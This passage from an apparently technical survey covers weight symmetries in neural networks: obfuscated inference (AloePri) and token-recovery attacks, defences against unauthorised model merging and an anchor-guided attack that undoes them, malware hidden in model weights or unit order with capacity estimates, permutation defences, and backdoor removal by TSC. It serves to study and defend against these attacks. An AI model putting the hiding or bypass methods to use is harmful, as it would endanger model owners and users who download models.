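Sorting defeats a permutation because shuffling leaves each value unchanged. A general invertible matrix M avoids this by replacing every value with a mixture of many. For example, mixing (2, −1) into its sum and difference gives (1, 3), which contains neither original value. But applying ReLU after mixing gives (1, 3), while applying it before mixing gives (2, 0), which mixes to (2, 2). Mixing therefore cannot simply replace shuffling at the nonlinear layers, although it can disguise the residual stream between them. The weights also have to undo the mixing, so using a new M for every query would mean transforming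 them again each time.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, use mixing matrices that the client generates once, in advance. "Covariant obfuscation" means disguising the data and the weights together, so that the disguised model works on disguised data. Their system, AloePri, is for a client who wants to run an open model on someone else's server without revealing prompts or answers. The client prepares a disguised copy of the model as follows:

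1. Add random noise to the token embeddings and the output matrix.
2. Shuffle the vocabulary with a secret permutation, so that each token stands for another.
3. Mix the coordinates of the residual stream with random key matrices, which also add 256 extra coordinates in the standard setting.
4. Disguise the inside of each layer with the symmetries available there, such as reordering heads, rotating query and key pairs, and reordering and rescaling MLP units.

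The client then replaces every token of a prompt with its substitute and sends the result. The server runs the disguised model like any other and returns an answer encoded using the same substitutions. The outputs only approximate those of the original model, because of the noise and because RMSNorm would require the key matrices to preserve lengths exactly, which they do not.

Lin and colleagues report that AloePri reduces accuracy by at most 3.5% on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, and runs as fast as ordinary inference. They tested it against Thomas and colleagues' sorting and matching method, here applied to the disguised and public weights. The method recovered 4.8% of tokens for DeepSeek but 25% for Qwen3-14B, so protection varies considerably by model. With half the noise in the embeddings, the method recovered more than 30% of tokens for Qwen2.5-14B.

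Another test measured how many tokens an attacker could recover from the activations. With noise alone, the attacker recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden states and 87% from the attention scores. The key matrices reduced the figure for hidden states to 0.8% but did not reduce the figure for attention scores, because the query and key weights undo the mixing. Reordering the heads and the coordinate pairs inside them brought both figures to zero.

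Inside the MLP, the server still sees the values of XW_gate in shuffled form, because the activation function does not allow mixing. These values come from the noisy model and differ from the public model's. The test covered hidden states and attention scores but not these values, so it does not show whether sorting them would reveal the prompt.

Like any substitution cipher, the fixed vocabulary code leaves token frequencies unchanged, which an attacker can exploit. Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who matched tokens by frequency, using other medical texts from the same collection as the client's. The correct token was among the attacker's top ten guesses 3.2% of the time and among the top hundred 16.5% of the time. They did not give the attacker the plain text of any of the client's prompts. A server that had one, such as standard instructions sent with every request, could work out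 the code for each token in it and recognise those tokens in all later prompts.

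## Reordering weights to stop model merging

A company that publishes a model's weights may be willing to let anyone run the model but not merge it into their own models. A licence can forbid merging, but violations are hard to trace. A matched reordering can hinder merging because the published model still works, but mixing its weights with another model's combines unrelated units.

### How merging works

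Many published models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Model merging combines several of them into one model without further training. The classic method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base weights θ₀ from each fine-tuned model's weights θᵢ to get a task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. It then adds the task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

The number λ sets the strength of the changes. With two models and λ = 1/2, the result is the average of their weights. Newer methods trim or reweight the task vectors first, but most still add them position by position. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a public model library.

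For example, suppose a base network with two hidden units computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x. Model A has learned to double positive inputs, and model B to triple the size of negative ones. The table shows the results of merging them with λ = 1, before and after A's owner swaps its two units.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
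| Base | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| A | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| A and B merged | (1, −1) | (2, 3) | 6 | 9 |
| A with its units swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | 6 | 3 |
| Swapped A and B merged | (−1, 1) | (1, 4) | 12 | 3 |

The first merged network has both skills, but the second has neither. Reordering can even ruin a merge between a network and a reordered copy of itself. The base has incoming weights (1, −1) and its swapped copy has (−1, 1), and both compute the absolute value. Averaging them gives incoming weights (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

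Fine-tuned models can be merged because they start from the same weights and move only a short distance, so the unit at a given position has roughly the same role in each model. The defences in this section move the published weights far from those starting weights, with little or no change to the function they compute.

### PaRaMS

PaRaMS, a defence by Wei and colleagues, reorders the hidden units of each MLP. A random order would already disrupt merging, but PaRaMS searches for the order that puts the weights as far as possible from the base model's. This is an assignment problem like the one in neuron matching, except that the goal is the worst total match instead of the best.

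In each attention head, PaRaMS multiplies each query coordinate by a random number and divides the matching key coordinate by the same number, so the attention scores don't change. It rescales the values and the output matrix in the same way.

Wei and colleagues tested PaRaMS on ViT-B/32, an image model, by merging pairs of models fine-tuned on seven datasets. An ordinary merge of a model for satellite images and one for handwritten digits, for example, scored 96.89% on the satellite images and 99.46% on the digits. Protecting the satellite model before the merge reduced these scores to 9.26% and 9.58%, so the digit model's skill was lost too. Merging a protected Stable Diffusion model, which generates images, produced little but noise. Protection also reduced a merged Llama 2 model's accuracy at classifying emotions in text from 97.6% to 21.4%.

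### MergeLock and MergeBarrier

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes MergeLock, which leaves the MLPs alone because reordering is easy to reverse there. MergeLock instead uses the invertible matrices that attention allows between queries and keys and between values and outputs. It draws a separate pair of matrices for each head and builds each one from a random matrix, a permutation and a rescaling.

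MergeLock moves the weights much further than PaRaMS does. In a model fine-tuned on photographs of scenes, the query and key weights were on average 0.3 from the base model's after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS and 270.3 after MergeLock. The owner can give the secret matrices to chosen partners, who can then restore the original weights and merge the model.

*Do Not Merge My Model!* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes MergeBarrier, which treats attention and MLPs differently. In attention, it multiplies the query and key weights by the same orthogonal matrix P, which cancels in the scores. Setting P = −I would damage the merged model most, since the average of W_Q and −W_Q is zero, but an attacker could flip the signs back. MergeBarrier therefore flips the weights only along the directions in which they are largest.

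In the MLPs, MergeBarrier replaces the activation function σ with a polynomial that approximates it near a chosen point z₀. Let b be the bias of the first layer and W the matrix of the second. The published file contains, in place of W, the matrices

Ŵₙ = W · Diag(σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!) for n = 0, 1, 2, …

where σ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of σ. The new MLP multiplies each Ŵₙ by the nth powers of the hidden values' distances from z₀ and adds up the results. This is an approximation, not a symmetry, and it takes more computation. The cost in accuracy was small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a protected 13-billion-parameter model scored 57.88%, compared with 58.76% before.

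In models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama 2, the matrices between queries and keys can only rotate and rescale each coordinate pair. PaRaMS must therefore scale both coordinates of a pair by the same factor, and MergeLock and MergeBarrier have far fewer matrices to choose from.

### The base model as a reference

All three defences assume that the person merging the models cannot undo the transformation. But only models that share a base can be merged, and task arithmetic uses the base weights directly. The person merging therefore nearly always has the base to use as a reference model, and a fine-tuned model stays close to it.

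Wei and colleagues tested this objection on PaRaMS themselves. Their attacker looks for the order and the scaling factors that bring the protected weights as close as possible to the base. They merged a model for reading house numbers with six others:

| Defence | Attacker | Accuracy of the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Merges directly | 84.13% |
| PaRaMS | Merges directly | 7.12% |
| PaRaMS | Undoes the defence first | 80.32% |
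| PaRaMS with dropout | Undoes the defence first | 64.35% |

Dropout here means setting a random 10% of the weights to zero before publication, which lowered the protected model's accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%. Wei and colleagues argue that PaRaMS is still useful without dropout, because an attacker has to know about the method and solve an assignment problem. These are modest obstacles, since the method is public and the assignment problem is easy to solve.

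MergeLock seemed to do better than PaRaMS when Wang and colleagues tried to align protected models with unprotected ones before merging. For the scene model, alignment raised the average accuracy of merges from 5.9% to 77.8% under PaRaMS, but only from 3.8% to 5.4% under MergeLock. However, the attack on MergeLock used only rotations and reflections, which cannot undo a secret matrix that, for example, doubles one coordinate and halves another. The test therefore leaves open whether a method that allows any invertible matrix would succeed.

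### The anchor-guided attack

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues published such a method. They call the public base model the anchor. Let W be a base attention matrix, τ the change from fine-tuning and M the owner's secret matrix, so that the published matrix is W_pub = (W + τ)M. The attack finds the matrix T that makes

‖W_pubT − W‖

as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution. Because τ is small, T comes out close to M⁻¹, and W_pubT is close to the fine-tuned weights W + τ.

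Suppose a base matrix has one column, (2, 1, 2). Fine-tuning changes it to (2.1, 0.9, 2), and the owner multiplies it by 5 to get (10.5, 4.5, 10). The attacker finds the factor that brings this closest to the base column, which is 0.197, near the correct 0.2. Multiplying by 0.197 gives (2.07, 0.89, 1.97), which preserves most of what fine-tuning changed.

For the MLPs, the attack recovers the order of the hidden units by solving the assignment problem described earlier. The recovery is exact if fine-tuning changed the weights little enough.

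Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the attention weights is at most ‖τ‖, the size of the fine-tuning change. This guarantees only that the attack does no worse than copying the base weights, which would also give an error of ‖τ‖. Their proof also shows that least squares removes the part of τ in the span of the fine-tuned matrix's columns. A head in ViT-B/32 has 64 columns of 768 numbers each, so if τ points in a random direction, the attack removes only about a twelfth of its squared size. Applied to a whole 768 × 768 matrix at once, the same calculation would return the base weights and lose all the fine-tuning.

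The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on each of eight image datasets, then protected one model at a time and merged it with the other seven by task arithmetic. The table gives the accuracy on the protected model's task, averaged over the eight models.

| Defence | Merged directly | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23% | – |
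| PaRaMS | 5.49% | 66.39% |
| PaRaMS with dropout | 5.50% | 64.98% |
| MergeLock | 5.10% | 66.39% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32% | 60.80% |
| PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier together | 4.16% | 60.66% |

The attacker does not need to know which models are protected, or how. Guo and colleagues applied the attack to every model, and an unprotected model's own accuracy stayed at 88.81% on average. The attack also worked on the language model Qwen2-7B, where merged models scored an average of 49.10% without a defence, 2.26% under MergeLock and 49.01% after the attack.

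### Why recovery from MergeBarrier is weaker

The attack can undo MergeBarrier's matrix in attention, but Guo and colleagues consider its polynomial MLPs impossible to invert reliably. They use the base model's MLPs instead, which discards whatever those layers learned in fine-tuning. The drop in performance is largest for GPT-2, where merged models scored 59.86% after the attack, compared with 68.79% without a defence.

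Li and colleagues' own results suggested that this substitution would work. When they used MergeBarrier to protect only the MLPs and the attacker put back the base MLPs, the merged models kept about 87% of the accuracy of unprotected ones. Most of the protection therefore came from combining the MLP and attention parts, and it disappears once an attacker can undo the attention part.

Li and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the original MLP weights, because the error of the polynomial approximation turns the task into a learning-with-errors problem. This argument has the same gap as the one for ArrowCloak, since expressing a task as an instance of a hard problem does not show that the task itself is hard. Their formula also points to an easier attack, which Guo and colleagues did not use. Each Ŵₙ is the original matrix W with its columns rescaled, and the approximation error affects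 the model's output but not these matrices. An attacker who has Ŵ₀ therefore has the direction of every column with a nonzero scaling factor, and can estimate the column's length from the matching column in the base model.

### Fine-tuning away from the base

Guo and colleagues' proposed remedy is to make the fine-tuning change larger. Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning adds a penalty to the training loss for each attention matrix W that is still too close to its base version W₀:

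max(0, 0.05‖W₀‖ − ‖W − W₀‖)

The penalty pushes W away until the distance reaches 5% of the size of W₀. (The published formula has min instead of max, which would not have the effect the text describes.) The owner then applies secret invertible matrices to attention, as in MergeLock. The penalty does not apply to the MLPs, because the attack compares only the directions of their weights.

An earlier defence, MergeGuard, also intervenes in training. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, first spread the task's information over many weights by penalising large ones, then subtract a small part of the task vector at selected positions. Guo and colleagues compared both defences with MergeLock on ViT-B/32:

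| Defence | Model's own accuracy | Merged directly | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.81% | 67.23% | – |
| MergeLock | 88.81% | 5.10% | 66.39% |
| MergeGuard | 86.31% | 33.97% | 50.56% |
| Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning | 88.11% | 4.63% | 27.42% |

Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning gives the best protection of the methods discussed here and reduces accuracy only slightly. It was less effective for GPT-2, where merged models still scored 54.91% after the attack. The owner also has to apply it during fine-tuning, so it cannot protect a finished model without more training.

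These tests used the original attack, which solves for the queries and keys separately and so generally changes the function the model computes. An attacker could instead find T for the queries and apply the matching inverse, T⁻ᵀ, to the keys, as Wei and colleagues' attack on PaRaMS does with scaling factors. The resulting model would work exactly as well as the published one, however far fine-tuning had moved the weights, and T would only need to be accurate enough to bring them near the base model's. It is still unknown whether anchor-repulsive fine-tuning would withstand this attack.

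### Training a model to fail when rescaled

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, dispense with secret transformations altogether. Their method, TRAP², uses the fact that merging usually rescales each model's change to the base. Averaging eight models, for instance, multiplies each change by 1/8. TRAP² trains the change Δ so that it works at full strength and fails at other strengths, by minimising

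L(W₀ + Δ) − λ · average of L(W₀ + sΔ)/s

Here L is the loss on the task, λ sets the balance between the two aims, and s is a random strength some distance from 1. Dividing by s compensates for the weaker training signal when s is small. The fragility is learned by the model itself, so an attacker has no hidden order or matrix to recover.

TRAP² also covers a common kind of release that symmetries cannot protect. Many developers publish only an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights that users add to their own copy of the base model. A secret matrix cancels out only if the owner can also apply it to the base weights. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters for ViT-B/32, the models' own accuracy fell from 88% to about 6% or less. PaRaMS left the adapters usable but did not hinder merging.

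Adapters protected with TRAP² averaged 88.13% accuracy on their own, compared with 88.12% for ordinary adapters and 42.5% for the base model without an adapter. Jang and colleagues then merged protected adapters with unprotected ones by several methods, some of which use data from the tasks.

| Procedure | Ordinary adapters | With TRAP² |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| CART, the merging method that TRAP² hindered least | 51.2% | 41.6% |
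| RegMean, which sets merging weights from data | 49.1% | 9.5% |
| Chain-of-Merges, which also uses data | 64.8% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning after merging | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| ProDistill, which learns merging weights from the original models' outputs | 73.8% | 49.2% |

An attacker without data ended up with a model no better than the base model, and an attacker with data gained only a few points over it. With the merging methods that use no data, the attacker could also use a validation set to choose the best merging strength.

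Each training step takes 1.72 times as long with TRAP², although training reached a given accuracy sooner than usual on five of the eight datasets. The owner has to tune λ separately for each dataset. Jang and colleagues also protected a ConvNeXt image model, which has no attention layers, and Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. They note that larger and more varied language models remain to be tested.

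### Copying the skill instead of the weights

A free-rider can avoid the protected weights by distillation. They run the protected model on unlabelled examples, record its outputs, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them. The new model learns the skill, but its weights are unprotected, so it merges normally. Wei and colleagues tried this against PaRaMS with dropout, and the merged model reached 82.27%, close to the 84.13% reached without a defence.

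They expect distillation to get around any defence that leaves the published model fully usable, but they consider it impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a model from scratch on the task. That comparison assumes the free-rider has labelled data. Someone who has only unlabelled examples can use the protected model to label them.

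## Reordering weights to destroy hidden data

In the defences above, a model's owner reorders the weights to limit what others can do with them. Someone who downloads a model can also reorder its weights, to protect themselves from data an attacker may have hidden in them.

### Data stored by position

A model rarely needs every digit of its weights. An attacker can set the last digits of three neighbouring weights, making them 0.513, 0.871 and 0.204, with almost no effect on the model. Anyone who knows the positions can then read the message 314. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy, and no anti-virus program flagged it.

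SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes an attacker who publishes a model with data hidden in its weights on a public platform. The model works as advertised, so users have no reason to suspect it. The hidden data do nothing until a program on the user's computer reads and reassembles them. Security researchers call malware delivered this way stegomalware, after steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files.

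Adding a little noise or training the model further destroys data hidden in the last digits of the weights. MaleficNet, a method from 2022, withstands both. It spreads the data faintly over many weights and adds an error-correcting code, which can reconstruct a message from a partly damaged copy. But it still relies on each weight being in its original position.

The user can therefore apply a random matched reordering. If the three weights become 0.871, 0.204 and 0.513, the model works as before, but the last digits at the same positions now give 143.

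This defence doesn't depend on a lasting secret, unlike schemes that hide weights. A thief trying to unlock a model can study its weights for months and compare them with a related public model. But an attacker hiding data in the weights has to choose where to put it before the user picks a random order. Nobody needs to undo the reordering, so the user can discard the permutation.

### Image models

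In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) tested weight reordering on five ResNet image classifiers containing up to 10 KB of data hidden with MaleficNet. Reordering made the data unreadable in all five without affecting accuracy.

Pruning and retraining did much worse than reordering the weights. In the three largest networks, pruning destroyed the data only after removing 75% of the weights, and the networks then kept 76% to 79% of their original accuracy. In the smallest network, even pruning 95% of the weights did not destroy the data. Retraining for up to 50 epochs destroyed the data in only one of the five networks.

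Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffled each layer's outputs and added a step that restores the order whenever the model runs, which made the networks 26% to 48% slower. Reordering the next layer's weights to match instead would avoid most of this delay, but they worried that an attacker might then try several permutations. That seems a weak reason to accept the delay, because a layer with just 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

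*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) uses matched reorderings, so the models still run at full speed. It reorders channels and hidden units in image models, except for channels that skip connections tie together. This moves 76% of the weights in DenseNet121, 80% in ResNet50 and all in VGG11, which has no skip connections. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, stayed the same in three of the four models tested and fell by 0.002 percentage points in VGG11.

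They also measured how much random noise it would take to destroy the hidden data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 hardly affected the models or the MaleficNet data. Destroying the data took a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.01 already reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 81% to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes.

### Language models

Gilkarov and Dubin also applied NeuPerm to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They reordered the hidden units in each MLP and reordered the key-value heads along with the query heads that share them. This moved about 889 million of 1.5 billion parameters, or 60%. The MaleficNet data can be read only if its signal-to-noise ratio is at least 1, and the reordering lowered that ratio from about 7 to between −0.9 and −2.1.

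An attacker who knows about NeuPerm can hide the data in the 40% of weights it doesn't move. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that their method does nothing against data that fit entirely in such weights. At one bit per weight, that part of Llama-3.2-1B can hold about 76 MB.

NeuPerm uses only permutations that stay within one part of a layer, so it leaves the token embeddings unchanged. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Danny Wood and James Stringer also permute the residual stream, which can reorder the embeddings, the normalisation weights and every matrix in the layers. They then permute the hidden units of each MLP separately.

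The comparison of the two methods used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each trial involved hiding data in a single matrix, reordering the model's weights and trying to read the data back. The table gives the share of trials in which reordering made the data unreadable.

| Location and defence | MaleficNet, small | Last digits, small | Last digits, whole matrix | Signs of scattered weights |
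|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, NeuPerm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings, Wood and Stringer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MLP matrix, NeuPerm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MLP matrix, Wood and Stringer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Query matrix, NeuPerm | 77% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Query matrix, Wood and Stringer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Why a few heads are a weakness

NeuPerm moves the weights of the query matrix but still fails to destroy the data in up to 23% of trials. The reason is that TinyLlama has only four key-value heads per layer, and NeuPerm moves all the query weights that belong to one head as a single block. Four blocks have 4! = 24 possible orders:

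| Blocks left in place | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |

Three blocks cannot stay in place without the fourth, because only one position is left for it.

How often the data survive depends on how they are spread:

- **Within the first block.** The data survive if that block stays where it is. The other three blocks can then take any of 3! = 6 orders, so the chance is 6 in 24, or 25%.
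- **Over the whole matrix, with error correction.** In Wood and Stringer's trials, the MaleficNet data survived when at least two blocks stayed in place. That is true of 6 + 1 = 7 orders, or 29%.
- **Over the whole matrix, without error correction.** Every block has to stay in place, which happens in 1 order out of 24, or 4%.

The measured failure rates of 23%, 23% and 2% are close to these predictions, allowing for random variation over 100 trials. Larger models have the same problem. Llama 3.3 70B has eight key-value heads, so data in the first block survive one time in eight.

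Gilkarov and Dubin's security proof wrongly assumes that each hidden bit moves independently of the others. With four blocks, the probability that 1,000 bits all stay in place would then be (1/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But bits in the same block move together, so if all 1,000 are in one block, the probability is 1/4.

A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, however many items there are, because each of the n items has a 1/n chance of staying. One unmoved unit hardly matters among the 5,632 hidden units of a TinyLlama MLP, but one unmoved head out of four leaves a quarter of the matrix in place.

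Wood and Stringer therefore use derangements, which are permutations that leave nothing in place. For four heads, these are the nine orders in the top row of the table. They draw random permutations until one is a derangement. About 37% of the permutations of a long list are derangements, so this takes fewer than three draws on average.

Deranging only the heads would move each block intact to one of three other places, so someone who checked every place could still find data that fit in one block. Permuting the residual stream as well prevents this by scrambling the weights inside each block. If that permutation is also a derangement, no weight in the query matrix keeps its position.

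### Hidden data that do not depend on position

Reordering leaves all the altered digits in the file, so the defence works only as long as nobody can put them back in order. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt by sorting the units by a fixed rule before hiding the data and again before reading it, or by repeating the same data in every unit. Repetition leaves much less room for data. Sorting is fragile because small changes to the weights can alter the order, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues are unsure whether data hidden this way would survive retraining or pruning.

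Gilkarov and Dubin suggest extending their method to other symmetries. Rescaling the ungated values of a gated MLP, for example, would change nearly all the last digits of the weights involved.

### Data in the order itself

Wood and Stringer also showed that the symmetry can help an attacker, because the order of a model's units can carry data. Three units A, B and C have six possible orders, so a sender and a receiver could agree that ABC means 00, ACB means 01, BAC means 10 and BCA means 11. In general, n distinguishable units can carry log₂(n!) bits, rounded down. The receiver needs only a canonical order, which is the rule that decides which unit counts as A, which as B and so on, and can read the data without the original model.

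The capacity follows from Stirling's approximation:

log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂(n/e) + ½ log₂(2πn)

The order of the 4,096 coordinates in Mistral 7B's residual stream can hold 43,250 bits. The order of the 14,336 MLP hidden units in each of its 32 layers can hold another 177,267 bits. The total is 5,715,794 bits, or about 714 KB.

| Model | Residual stream | MLP hidden units | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
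| TinyLlama | 2,048 | 22 × 5,632 | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 × 14,336 | 714 KB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 768 × 2,880 | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 80 × 28,672 | 3.8 MB |

GPT-OSS 20B can carry almost four times as much data in the order of its hidden units as Mistral 7B can, because the units in each of its 768 experts can be reordered independently.

As a test, Wood and Stringer stored a 703,718-byte animated image in Mistral 7B and recovered it perfectly. They then applied their defence, which destroyed the image.

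This method can hide far less data than changing digits can. The 714 KB are about 0.005% of Mistral 7B's weight file, whereas the malware in *EvilModel* took up a fifth of its model's file. But the attacker doesn't have to change any weight's value or retrain the model. Storing the model at lower precision, or pruning it, would generally destroy the data by changing the canonical order.

Users cannot reliably detect data hidden this way. Training leaves the units in an arbitrary order, so an order that carries an encrypted message looks like any other to someone who doesn't know the rule for reading it. Comparing the model with the original would reveal the reordering, but users often have no original. Wood and Stringer therefore recommend reordering every model from an untrusted source. The user must do this without running any code that came with the model, for instance by loading only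 the weights or working in an isolated environment.

### Reshuffling every dimension

Permuting the residual stream is enough to defeat the earlier hiding methods, because it moves every weight in a model without extra biases. It does not remove data from the order of the MLP's hidden units. Suppose each row of a matrix belongs to one hidden unit, and the receiver ranks the rows by their largest entry:

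```
original        columns swapped     rows swapped
 5  1               1  5                2  3
 2  3               3  2                5  1
```

In the original matrix, the row with the larger maximum comes first. Swapping the columns, as a permutation of the residual stream would, moves every number but leaves that row first, so the message stays the same. The message changes only if the rows are swapped.

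The user must therefore reshuffle every dimension whose order could carry data. Wood and Stringer permute the residual stream and the hidden units of every MLP or expert. For GPT-OSS, they also permute the experts and the attention heads. A careful user would also reshuffle the value coordinates inside each attention head, since they too can be reordered without changing the model's output. In Mistral 7B, their order could carry about 23 KB.

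Reshuffling removes data hidden in the order of the weights more thoroughly than data hidden in their digits. If the new order is completely random, it is equally likely whatever the message was, so no trace of the message is left. Requiring a derangement, in which nothing keeps its original position, weakens this only slightly, by revealing about 1.4 bits per shuffled dimension.

### What rounding costs

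In theory, a matched reordering leaves a model's outputs exactly the same, but in practice rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes millions of long sums, often in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

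Wood and Stringer measured the effect by running the original and reordered models on 500 Wikipedia sentences. At each position, they checked whether both versions ranked the same next token first. They also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. For comparison, they ran the same tests on quantised models. The reordering figures are the worst of five random permutations.

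| Change | TinyLlama: divergence | TinyLlama: same first choice | Mistral 7B: divergence | Mistral 7B: same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.0006 | 98.69% | 0.0019 | 98.61% |
| 8-bit quantisation (Q8_0) | 0.0021 | 97.60% | 0.0010 | 98.43% |
| 8-bit quantisation (LLM.int8()) | 0.0163 | 93.22% | 0.0094 | 94.93% |
| 6-bit quantisation (Q6_K) | 0.0213 | 94.60% | 0.1028 | 95.11% |

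Reordering therefore changes the outputs about as much as the mildest quantisation in common use does, and much less than the other two kinds do. GPT-OSS 20B was somewhat more sensitive. Its first choice of token stayed the same at about 97% of positions, possibly because a tiny rounding difference can change which expert its router selects.

To confirm that rounding was the cause, Wood and Stringer repeated the TinyLlama test at higher precision. With 32-bit numbers, the average divergence fell from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and the first choices agreed at 100.00% of positions. A user who needs closer agreement can therefore run the reordered model at higher precision.

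If a reordered model outputs a different token from the original, its answer is not necessarily worse. In Gilkarov and Dubin's tests, reordered copies of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 18.01 on a question-answering benchmark, compared with 18.09 for the original, and individual copies varied by about 0.2. But the rest of an answer can diverge after the first different token, so a reordered model may not reproduce long answers word for word.

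### Backdoors

A backdoor is part of the function a model computes. For example, a classifier might recognise road signs correctly but label any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit. A matched reordering doesn't change the output for any input, including those with the trigger, so the backdoor works as well as before. The same is true of any change that preserves the function exactly.

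Peng and colleagues nevertheless use reordering as one step in removing backdoors. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), combines reordering with training on a small set of clean examples, which do not contain the trigger.

In the first stage, TSC makes a copy of the suspect model and, much as PaRaMS does, reorders its units so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still has the backdoor. TSC then trains a curve through weight space from the original weights θ_A to the reordered weights θ_B:

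θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

Here t runs from 0 to 1. The two ends stay fixed, and training adjusts the weights θ_M so that models all along the curve do well on the clean examples. TSC keeps the model at t = 0.4, whose weights are 36% θ_A, 48% θ_M and 16% θ_B.

Mixing mismatched units damages everything the model has learned, just as averaging the absolute-value network with its swapped copy stopped it from computing absolute values. Training on clean examples then repairs the model's normal behaviour, which the model needs to fit those examples. It doesn't need the backdoor to fit them, so this training doesn't push the weights towards restoring it.

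After the first stage, the model usually performs poorly on ordinary inputs. In the second stage, TSC reorders its weights to match the original model as closely as possible, trains another curve between the two, and again takes the model at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the accuracy but brings back some of the backdoor. For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues repeat both stages three times, with a little fine-tuning in between.

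An earlier defence, mode connectivity repair (MCR), trains a similar curve between the suspect model and a slightly fine-tuned copy, without reordering the weights. The table compares the two defences on image classifiers, with both using 5% of the training data as clean examples. The percentage after each attack is the share of training images the attacker poisoned. BadNet adds a small patch to an image, Blended overlays a faint picture, and SSBA uses an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

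| Dataset and attack | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: MCR | Attack success: TSC | Accuracy: before and after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet 5% | 88.74% | 7.62% | 1.90% | 92.64% → 89.19% |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA 5% | 94.91% | 92.06% | 2.18% | 93.27% → 89.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended 1% | 94.88% | 93.10% | 12.46% | 93.76% → 91.12% |
| ImageNet100, BadNet 1% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 0.14% | 84.56% → 78.06% |
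| ImageNet100, Blended 1% | 98.04% | 97.58% | 6.35% | 84.90% → 75.88% |

MCR fails in most of these cases because fine-tuning barely moves the copy, so all the models along the curve are similar to the original and keep its backdoor. Reordering moves the other end of the curve far from the original without reducing accuracy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reordering, since TSC also has a second stage and several rounds.

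Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack works less than 15% of the time, and TSC met this standard against every attack they tried. It usually lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 9 on ImageNet100, a considerably larger loss than rounding causes in an ordinary reordering. On CLIP, a model trained to link images with captions, TSC reduced the attack's success rate from at least 97% to below 2%, while MCR had almost no effect.

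The experiments are stronger evidence for TSC than the theorem, which shows only that a worse match between the two ends of the curve raises an upper bound on the loss along it. The loss on poisoned inputs can stay low even when that bound rises. Peng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their backdoors to survive along such a curve, and they report that TSC still removed the backdoors. All these tests used image models.

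## Watermarks and fingerprints that must survive reordering

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites this case to explain why developers want to be able to recognise their models after a leak.

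A developer can put a white-box watermark into a model before releasing it, or rely on a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a trait that the trained model already has, so it works even after the model is released. In either case, a thief can reorder the units before anyone inspects the model.

### Reading a mark by projection

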